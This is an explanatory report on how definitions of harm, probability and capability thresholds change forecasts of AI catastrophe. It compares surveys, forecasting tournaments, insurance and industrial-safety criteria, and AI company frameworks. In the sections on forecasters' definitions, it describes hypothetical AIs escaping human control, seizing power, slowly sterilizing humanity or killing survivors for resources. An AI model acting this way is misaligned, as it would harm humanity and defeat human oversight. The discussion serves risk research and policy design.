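# How the choice of harm threshold shapes AI catastrophe forecasts and policy triggers

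## What is a harm threshold, and what does it decide?

A harm threshold is the amount of harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe. Forecasters, AI companies and lawmakers all plan around AI catastrophes, but they set the threshold at very different levels. Laws in California and New York set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage above $1 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses these laws as a benchmark. Some forecasting surveys set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, and some researchers reserve their gravest category for harms from which humanity could never recover.

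The gap between these thresholds can make the same group of people seem to contradict itself. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, but put the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts are consistent because the threshold for a catastrophe was much higher. It required the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. A tenth of the world's population is now over 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 deaths used in the first threshold.

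The choice of harm threshold affects company commitments and bets as well as headlines. If a company promises extra safeguards against catastrophe, that promise doesn't cover harms below its threshold. A forecaster who bet on a catastrophe can collect only if people agree afterwards that one took place.

### The parts of a definition

People quote the size of the harm when they cite a threshold. Two definitions with the same number can cover different events because they differ in some other part.

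A harm threshold needs a unit, which may be deaths, injuries, dollars, a share of humanity, or something harder to count, such as lost rights. If several governments used AI surveillance to make themselves permanent and nobody died, the event would score zero on a threshold measured in deaths. It could well reach the top level of the severity scale that MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave to a panel of experts, because that scale covers ten kinds of harm and its top level for democratic norms includes "authoritarian lock-in". A threshold stated as a share of humanity must also specify what happens to those people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, and lists mass unemployment among its examples, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold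 requires 10% of people to die.

The exact wording of a threshold's size can decide whether an event counts. If an AI-guided aircraft crashes and kills exactly 50 people, it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of "at least 50" but not the statutory threshold, which Anterola and colleagues give as "more than 50".

A catastrophe forecast depends on two time windows. The first is the period that the forecast covers. According to *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes*, Latchman's introduction to the models that insurers use, a loss with a 1% chance of occurring in any one year has a 9.6% chance of occurring at least once in ten years, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. Over the 24 years from 2027 to the end of 2050, the same calculation gives about 21%. Two forecasters who answer "1%" and "21%" may therefore agree completely, if the first is answering for next year and the second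 for the years to 2050. (This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which few people believe about AI.) The second window is the time within which the harm has to occur. An AI-designed crop disease that starved 1.5% of humanity every year for eight years would kill about 12% in all, but it would never meet the panel's definition of a catastrophe, because no five-year period would contain more than about 7.5%.

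Many definitions also have a single-incident clause, which requires the whole harm to come from one event. If a faulty AI dosing tool killed two patients in each of forty hospitals, the 80 deaths would be well past a threshold of 50, but a court or a forecasting platform might see forty small incidents and no large one. Insurers have long distinguished between the two counts. As the NAIC, the body of US state insurance regulators, explains in *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), a modeler can rank years by their largest single loss or by the sum of all their losses. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, includes a worked example that simulates ten years with ten losses in each. Only one year has a single loss above 3,000, but six years have total losses above 3,000.

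Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They warn that this figure isn't directly comparable to California's $1 billion threshold, which covers property damage from a single incident. Annual losses could total hundreds of times the statutory amount without any single attack reaching it.

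The causation clause sets how closely AI must be involved for the harm to count. It might require that AI caused the deaths, that it contributed materially, or only that the deaths were "AI-related". Suppose a poisoner asks a chatbot forty questions, thirty-nine of which a good library could have answered, and then kills 60 people. A strict clause might exclude this case, but a loose one would include it. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine, though others rejected this premise. If the first group is right, a loose enough clause turns a forecast about AI into a forecast about catastrophes in general.

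Finally, some definitions join several harms with "or", so any one of them is enough. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the expert study mentioned above, describes catastrophic harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Under this definition, an AI-run trading system that caused $150 billion in damage would qualify even if nobody was hurt.

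Adding another criterion to a harm threshold with "or" can raise the probability of meeting it but cannot lower it. Suppose the chance of a million deaths is 1%, the chance of $100 billion in losses is 8%, and the chance of both together is 0.5%. The chance of at least one is then 1 + 8 − 0.5 = 8.5%. Someone who hears "8.5% chance of catastrophe" and pictures a million deaths would overestimate the chance of that outcome more than eightfold. The MIT study's main result can be misread in the same way. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The 10% figure alone doesn't show how much of that probability comes from deaths, how much from financial losses and how much from harm to democracy.

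### Harm, probability and capability

A harm threshold doesn't specify how likely the harm is or which AI models could cause it. Two other kinds of threshold cover those questions, and people confuse all three.

A probability threshold is the highest chance of a given harm that a company or regulator will accept. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite this limit and several like it in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their term "risk threshold" covers both severity and likelihood, so it corresponds to a harm threshold combined with a probability threshold.

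A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which a company or law requires extra safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It need not mention deaths or odds at all. The vocabulary is unsettled here. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the name "risk thresholds" for levels that, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it had defined by what a model can do. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, had to define the words for the 166 experts who took part, and they warn that some practitioners use "capability threshold" for the ability alone while others include the safeguards that go with it. (A compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, is a cruder thing again. Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter, because computation is easy to measure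 and a poor guide to danger.)

Anterola and colleagues compare two cyberattack thresholds from 2025. Google DeepMind based its threshold on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI based its "High" level on what the model can do. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

A complete rule needs all three kinds. It says that the chance of harm Y must be no more than 1 in X, and that we assume a model would break this limit, without further safeguards, once it can do Z. Industrial safety rules have specified X and Y for decades. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion specifies the unit and size of the harm, the single-incident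 condition, the time window and the probability threshold. The HSE took the figure from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk "just tolerable" after improvements. It cautioned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites.

To turn a level of harm and a limit on its probability into a capability threshold, Koessler and colleagues propose a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's abilities to the harm. In an invented example using the HSE's numbers, ten groups a year try to release a pathogen, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and any success kills at least 50 people. The yearly chance of such an event is about 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 5,000. An AI model that doubled each group's chance of success would raise the yearly chance to the limit, so the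 capability threshold belongs at the level of ability that would cause that doubling.

If the harm threshold rises to 5,000 deaths, the limit stays at 1 in 5,000, and one successful release in ten is that deadly, the starting risk drops to 1 in 100,000 a year. A model could then multiply the groups' chances by twenty before anyone had to act. The safeguards would switch on much later, even though the attackers and the model are the same.

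All the inputs to such a calculation are unreliable, which is the main objection to using probabilities at all. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise companies to use a limit on harm and likelihood to help set a capability threshold, and then to rely mainly on that threshold, which they can test. They also found that, as of 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. A capability threshold set without considering likelihood may be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defenses.

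Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the average harm per success. This estimate does not require a line between catastrophe and lesser harm, but they still compare the result with the statutory thresholds afterwards.

### Why the probability falls as the threshold rises

The HSE's criterion was developed from curves that plot, for every number N, how often an accident might kill N *or more* people. Insurers draw the same kind of curve for financial losses. Its height at any point is the exceedance probability, the chance that harm reaches or exceeds a given size within a given period. If X is the harm done in the period and x is the threshold, this probability is P(X ≥ x).

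*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* has a small invented example, with five categories of hurricane and a fixed loss for each.

| Loss of at least | Hurricanes that cause it | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Any category | 8.73% |
| 3 million | Category 2 and above | 4.93% |
| 5 million | Category 3 and above | 1.99% |
| 8 million | Categories 4 and 5 | 0.90% |
| 15 million | Category 5 only | 0.30% |

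Each row includes only some of the hurricanes from the row above. Every year with a loss of at least 8 million is also a year with a loss of at least 5 million, so the larger loss cannot be more likely. As the threshold goes up, the chance of reaching it can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Thresholds of 6 million and 8 million both give 0.90%, because no hurricane in the example costs between 5 and 8 million. How steeply the chance falls depends on how common very large events are compared with large ones, and nobody has the data to settle that for AI.

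The guarantee holds only while every other part of the definition stays fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's 62% and its 1% to 5% come from definitions that differ in more than the size of the harm. The definition behind the 62% includes an alternative criterion measured in dollars, while the lower figures assume a stated pace of AI progress and count deaths within a five-year window. The difference in size probably accounts for most of the drop, but not all of it.

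A regulator can also lower the frequency it tolerates as the number of deaths rises. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of chemical sites to treat the 50-death criterion as one point on a line where ten times as many deaths means a tenth of the tolerable frequency. On that line, an accident killing 500 or more may occur at most once in 50,000 years, and one killing 5,000 or more at most once in 500,000. By this standard, raising the threshold in the pathogen example from 50 deaths to 5,000 while leaving the limit at 1 in 5,000 made the rule a hundred times too lax.

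### The sizes in use

Five sizes recur in forecasts, company policies and laws about AI. In order of deaths they are:

- 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage (state law in California and New York)
- thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars (OpenAI's safety framework)
- 1 million deaths, or $100 billion (the MIT expert study)
- 10% of humanity (forecasting surveys)
- extinction

The levels are in order by deaths but not by dollars. OpenAI's threshold is far lower than MIT's in deaths but higher in dollars. The event to which experts gave 62% doesn't fit any level, because its death threshold is the 50 used in the state laws and its dollar threshold is the $100 billion used in the MIT study. Extinction, the highest level, is narrower than what many writers mean by an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie, for instance, also include a permanent totalitarian regime, which many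 people could survive.

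## How have forecasters defined the most extreme AI outcomes?

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The other 89 were experts in fields related to these dangers.

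The organizers asked about two harm thresholds. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

Participants first forecast alone, then revised their numbers and written reasons in teams over four stages. They could win prizes for good reasoning. Nobody in 2022 could check a forecast about 2100, so for the long-range questions the organizers rewarded people who correctly guessed what other participants would predict. Two of the organizers had already warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022), that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

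Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the tournament's median forecasts for AI.

| Caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' was just over a sixth. The two groups were therefore proportionally further apart on extinction, where the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', than on catastrophe, where it was between five and six times as high.

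The drop from catastrophe to extinction also depends on the date. For the period to 2030, superforecasters gave 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction, a hundredfold difference. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe within eight years would almost certainly fall short of extinction, but were much less sure of that over eight decades.

Superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons differently at the two thresholds. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, which they put at 0.074% for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity but would be unlikely to kill everyone.

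The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, for all causes together, experts gave median forecasts of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Dangers other than AI made up much of the total risk.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Those questions were all short-range, so the results provide little evidence about which group is right about 2100.

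### What a count of deaths leaves out

Both of the tournament's thresholds count people. The organizers probably chose them because a question about a death toll is much easier to write than one about humanity losing control of its future. The institute kept the lower threshold for its 2026 panel of AI experts.

The catastrophe threshold covers a very wide range of outcomes. An event that killed 11% of humanity would count, and so would one that killed 99% and left about 80 million people alive. Many people would regard the second as much closer to extinction than to the first, but it would not count as extinction, because 80 million survivors is 16,000 times the limit of 5,000.

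The five-year window excludes slow harms, and the extinction threshold would exclude some of them too. In the institute's follow-up study, a skeptic with the pseudonym Blake asked why an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity would hurry, since it would be more or less immortal. It could sterilize people gradually instead. If an AI made everyone infertile in 2060, the youngest people in 2100 would be about 40, and billions might still be alive. AI would not have killed a tenth of humanity in any five-year period, and far more than 5,000 people would remain. The correct answer to both questions for 2100 would be no, even though humanity was certain to die out.

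Without a time window, though, the question would be hard to use. A large share of the people alive today will die over the next several decades, and someone would have to decide which of those deaths AI had caused. A short window makes a disaster easier to distinguish from ordinary mortality.

Definitions based on deaths also leave out futures in which people survive but lose all influence over what happens. Several readers of the tournament's results asked about this, and the follow-up study partly addressed it.

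### A definition that runs for a million years

Experts and superforecasters ended the tournament far apart on AI, and neither group had persuaded the other. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

The organizers recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to answer above 10%, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The study was designed to start from a large disagreement, so the size of that disagreement doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general.

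The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Any one of these outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years.
- The human population falls below 1 million and stays there for at least a million years.

Both kinds of collapse had to begin before 2100. A trillion dollars is about 1% of today's world output. One skeptic calculated that an economy that small would imply the death of at least 85% of the current population, so the second criterion is not purely economic.

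Under the causation clause, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half the panel worked on global health and half on long-run risks to humanity. The organizers illustrated this test for a related question about smaller disasters. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without them. A terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous than anything the terrorist could otherwise have obtained.

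The organizers defined a human as anyone who could trace their descent through live births to the people of 2022, or who could have children with them. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans would be left.

Participants then read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of this small convergence was unrelated to the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

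A few participants changed their forecasts because of the definition itself. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans do not immediately die out. A skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came in 2120 or 2220. The same skeptic later came down to 0.2%, partly because of the calculation about 85% of people dying. A closer reading of the question helped change this skeptic's forecast by a larger proportion than most participants' forecasts changed in two months of debate.

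### The camps come closer as the definition widens

The organizers also asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant answered 32% and the median skeptic 1%.

At a participant's suggestion, the study added a survey about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, whether through human misuse, an AI's intent or an accident. They also included a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low human well-being caused by people misusing AI or by AI without human direction. The survey measured well-being by the scores from 0 to 10 that people give their own lives in the *World Happiness Report*, and "very low" meant a score below 4 in the median country. The median country at the time was Bolivia, which scored about 5.7.

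| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Concerned ÷ skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any outcome in the wider set, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any outcome in the wider set, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The skeptics' and the concerned group's forecasts differ by a factor of 167 on the narrowest definition but nearly agree on the widest. The last step toward agreement comes from extending the period rather than adding harms, because the skeptics expected most of the trouble after 2100 and the concerned group expected most of it before.

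In percentage points, the gap between the camps grows from about 20 for existential catastrophe to 31 for the death of 60% of humanity, and shrinks only in the last row, to 10. The wider definition brought the camps closer together in terms of odds, but someone adding up expected deaths might see more disagreement in the second row than in the first.

The thousand-year figures are also rough. They come from subtracting each group's median for "none of these outcomes" (70% for the skeptics, 60% for the other group) from 100%. Adding up the skeptics' medians for the separate periods gives almost 40% instead of 30%. Medians of separate answers don't have to add up, and with eleven people in a group they often won't. The two groups' thousand-year forecasts are close on either calculation.

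Part of the disagreement is about whether an AI that killed most of humanity would also kill the rest. The skeptics' median forecast was about eight times higher for the death of 60% of humanity than for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was only 1.6 times higher. Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, including people in remote places, and doubted that an AI would bother. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Riley replied that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people on its own probably wouldn't care about sparing the rest. It would want their land and energy, see them as a threat, or kill them as a side effect of building things. But the two groups' medians for the death of 60% of humanity still differed by a factor of 32, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement is about more than whether a small number of people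 would survive.

The causation clause also raised some of the skeptics' answers. Blake gave 1.5% for the death of 60% of humanity. He explained that AI would be built into everything over the next 77 years, so it was hard to imagine a disaster on that scale, other than an asteroid, in which AI played no major part. On this reading, some of the skeptics' 1% reflects worry about nuclear war and engineered disease in a world full of AI, rather than about AI turning on people.

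Which group looks more worried depends on how the outcome is defined. For an AI that intentionally causes extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. But the skeptics gave higher probabilities of very low well-being. They gave 4%, against the concerned group's 2%, for cases where people misuse AI, for example to build a global surveillance state, and 2.5% against 1% for cases where AI lowers well-being without human direction. This is partly because participants had to treat the outcomes as mutually exclusive, so participants who gave extinction a higher probability had less left for other outcomes. Even so, a study that had asked only about dystopia might have labeled the two groups the other way around.

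Blake argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Several other skeptics called their own low forecasts worrying.

### A takeover with survivors

A commenter named Ryan objected to the study's definition in a reply to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post. He estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. If AI systems seized power, he expected the economy to grow enormously rather than shrink. He also expected whoever was in power to keep some humans alive.

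In his first example, AI systems escape human control and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people in taking over, but leave the survivors a tiny share of all resources, perhaps a billionth, which would still be enough to support a very large population. World output keeps growing and the population never falls below a million, so neither collapse criterion applies. In another example, AI systems become partners of a powerful country and slowly gain influence over it. A massacre would be too risky while they depend on human allies and pointless once they no longer need them. In a third, they win legal rights and outcompete people. In a fourth, they kill nearly everyone but keep the means to restore humanity, which they later do. The population would fall below a million, but would not stay there for a million years.

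Ryan conceded that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are, since everyone alive at the time could live a full and comfortable life. He counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would have lost its long-run potential.

The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, they could not find satisfactory resolution criteria (rules for deciding afterwards whether an outcome had happened) for either. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. The researchers felt that the forecasts supported this, because the concerned participants assigned high probabilities to the narrowly defined outcomes.

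This justifies the study as a comparison of two particular groups, but it doesn't show that the missing futures are unimportant. Even the wider set of outcomes leaves them out. For example, if AI systems ran the world and kept half of humanity alive and reasonably content, the well-being score would stay above 4 and the case would count as a good or middling outcome.

Another question in the study asked participants by what year they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". The typical concerned participant gave only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which suggests that this group put substantial probability on futures in which AI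 is in charge and humanity is still alive. The answers don't show how many of these futures would be disasters, because the question would also cover a world in which people happily chose to defer to AI advisers. The authors agreed that the question was "highly imperfect" and asked for better proposals.

Their own definition may not be much easier to resolve. Output and population can be measured, but confirming that a collapse had lasted would take a million years.

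The same study's question about explosive economic growth contains a partial remedy, because it excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Adding that exclusion to the definition of existential catastrophe would make it cover a violent takeover that left humans with almost nothing, however fast the AI economy grew. The definition would still omit gentler cases, in which people keep an economy worth more than $1 trillion but no longer decide anything important. Including those would require some measure of who controls resources and power, and the authors and their critic eventually agreed that this was the problem to work on.

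### Surveys that ask about disempowerment

The research group AI Impacts took the opposite approach in its surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and let respondents decide what that meant. This wording plainly covers Ryan's violent takeover and probably covers some of the peaceful ones. It doesn't specify a number of deaths or a level of output, and most versions don't give a date.

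The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, and different people received different versions of the question:

| Wording in the 2023 survey | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

The 2022 edition had produced the same medians, 5% for the first wording and 10% for the third. The third describes a narrower event, because if people fail to control an AI and it destroys them, an AI advance has destroyed them. Its probability therefore cannot be higher than that of the first, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the danger easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year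 limit should also have lowered the answer or left it unchanged, and the median didn't move.

AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, although "extremely bad" could include much more than extinction. The median stayed the same when the definition changed, which suggests that many respondents were expressing general concern rather than estimating the chance of a particular event. The tournament's participants, who had months to forecast and written definitions to work from, did give different probabilities for different thresholds.

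The answer format can matter even more than the definition. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about extinction. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different example probabilities. In the discussion of the tournament's results, a member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be much smaller among experts and still change their estimates enormously. The institute had not tested the two formats on either group.

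A February 2026 survey used similar wording to AI Impacts but added a date. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and work on other threats to humanity's survival, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

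The participants work on such risks professionally, so a high figure is unsurprising. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, which the critic estimated represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The result is better evidence of what this community believes than of how likely the outcome is.

The respondents' comments show that some of them were forecasting different things. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. If two respondents both answered 25%, one might have meant mostly deaths and the other mostly a peaceful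 transfer of power to machines.

The word "human" is also ambiguous here. When asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose takeovers by *people* using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Such a state would disempower nearly everyone, but its rulers would be human, so it's unclear whether respondents included it in their estimates of human disempowerment.

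## How much does the forecast change when the threshold moves?

If one group forecasts at a low threshold and another at a high one, the gap between their answers reflects differences between the groups as well as the change in threshold. Forecasts from the same group at more than one threshold show the threshold's effect more clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts answered at two very different thresholds in its ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

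The institute's project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Almost 350 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part in the first surveys (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The lower threshold was at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event by 2050, to which the median expert gave 62%. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The higher threshold was the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' medians for an AI-related catastrophe on that scale were:

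| Assumed pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

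Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one cuts the experts' median forecast for 2050 from 62% to 2%, a factor of 31. No other comparison in the survey produces as large a change for that date. Assuming rapid instead of slow progress multiplies the catastrophe forecast by five, and asking experts instead of the public multiplies the forecast for the smaller event by less than two. Still, a 31-fold drop is surprisingly small given that the higher threshold requires about 16 million times as many deaths.

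Forecasters also have to consider different dangers at the two thresholds. For the smaller event, they most often expected AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponization of AI by people ranked lower. A self-driving bus crash could kill 50 people, but no such accident could kill 820 million. Moving from the smaller threshold to the larger therefore means dropping most of the likely causes and considering a few unlikely ones.

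Experts also thought the pace of AI progress mattered more for the extreme outcome. Their median forecast of the cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, an increase of 52%. Between the same two scenarios, the probability they gave to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 rose fivefold, and the probability for 2030 rose more than twelvefold. The comparison is loose because one forecast is a sum of money and the other is a probability. A company that wants to know whether a faster model release adds risk could get a mild or an alarming answer, depending on the harm it asks about.

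### When a small change in the threshold matters more

Under rapid progress, experts gave a 50% chance that reported cybercrime losses in 2031 would reach $70 billion and a 25% chance that they would reach $93 billion, so raising the threshold by a third halved the probability.

Raising the threshold by one country also cut a forecast about authoritarian government by a factor of about five. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that four or more of the ten would be authoritarian by 2040, but only a 5% chance that five or more would be.

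A small change in a threshold can move one forecast far more than an enormous change moves another, depending on how wide a range of outcomes the forecasters consider plausible. Reported cybercrime losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, and with a record like that experts can commit to a fairly narrow range. Nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters, so experts spread their probability across many sizes of disaster, and multiplying the threshold by ten removes only a modest share of it.

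### Drawing a curve between two points

The panel's two answers cover 50 deaths and a tenth of humanity, and several of the thresholds in use fall between them. One way to estimate the probability at those thresholds is to draw an exceedance curve through the two points. The simplest such curve is a power law, which is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Statisticians often use power laws for harms that vary widely in size.

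The expected number of events makes a better vertical axis than probability because it has no upper limit, whereas probabilities bunch up near 100%. If events occur independently, a probability p of at least one event corresponds to an expected number of −ln(1 − p). The experts' 62% becomes −ln(0.38), or about 0.97 events by 2050, and their 2% becomes about 0.020.

Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 820 million increases it by about 7.21 powers of ten, because log₁₀(820,000,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 7.21. Over that range, the expected number of events falls by a factor of 48, or 1.68 powers of ten. The slope of the line is therefore −1.68 ÷ 7.21, or about −0.23, so every tenfold rise in the threshold divides the expected number of events by 10^0.23, or about 1.7.

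A million deaths is 4.30 powers of ten above 50. The line therefore gives 0.97 × 10^(−0.23 × 4.30), or about 0.096 events. That corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.096), or about 9%.

The same calculation with the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 gives a range:

| Experts' chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 | Slope | Each tenfold rise in deaths divides the expected events by | Implied chance of an event killing at least 1 million |
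|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (slow progress) | 0.27 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 2% (no pace assumed) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 5% (rapid progress) | 0.18 | 1.5 | 15% |

No expert gave any of the figures in the last column. They illustrate how such a curve works, and there are several reasons not to treat them as forecasts.

The 62% includes disasters that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, but the line treats all of it as the chance of 50 deaths. The causes that forecasters named most often, infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, could be very costly without killing many people. If half of the expected events qualified only through their cost, the line would start at 31% instead of 62%, and the implied chance of a million deaths would fall from 9% to 7%. That change is smaller than the gap between the scenarios.

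In the slow and rapid rows, the two ends of the line also assume different things about the pace of progress. Experts gave the 62% without assuming any pace, and would presumably have given a higher probability if told to expect rapid progress and a lower one if told to expect slow progress. The row with no assumed pace avoids this problem.

Using medians creates another problem, because the expert with the median forecast on one question may be far from the median on the other. One panelist might expect frequent accidents and no catastrophe, while another expects few accidents and a sudden takeover. A line through the two medians may not match either panelist's forecasts.

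The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful. Some panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, an early disaster makes a later, larger one less likely.

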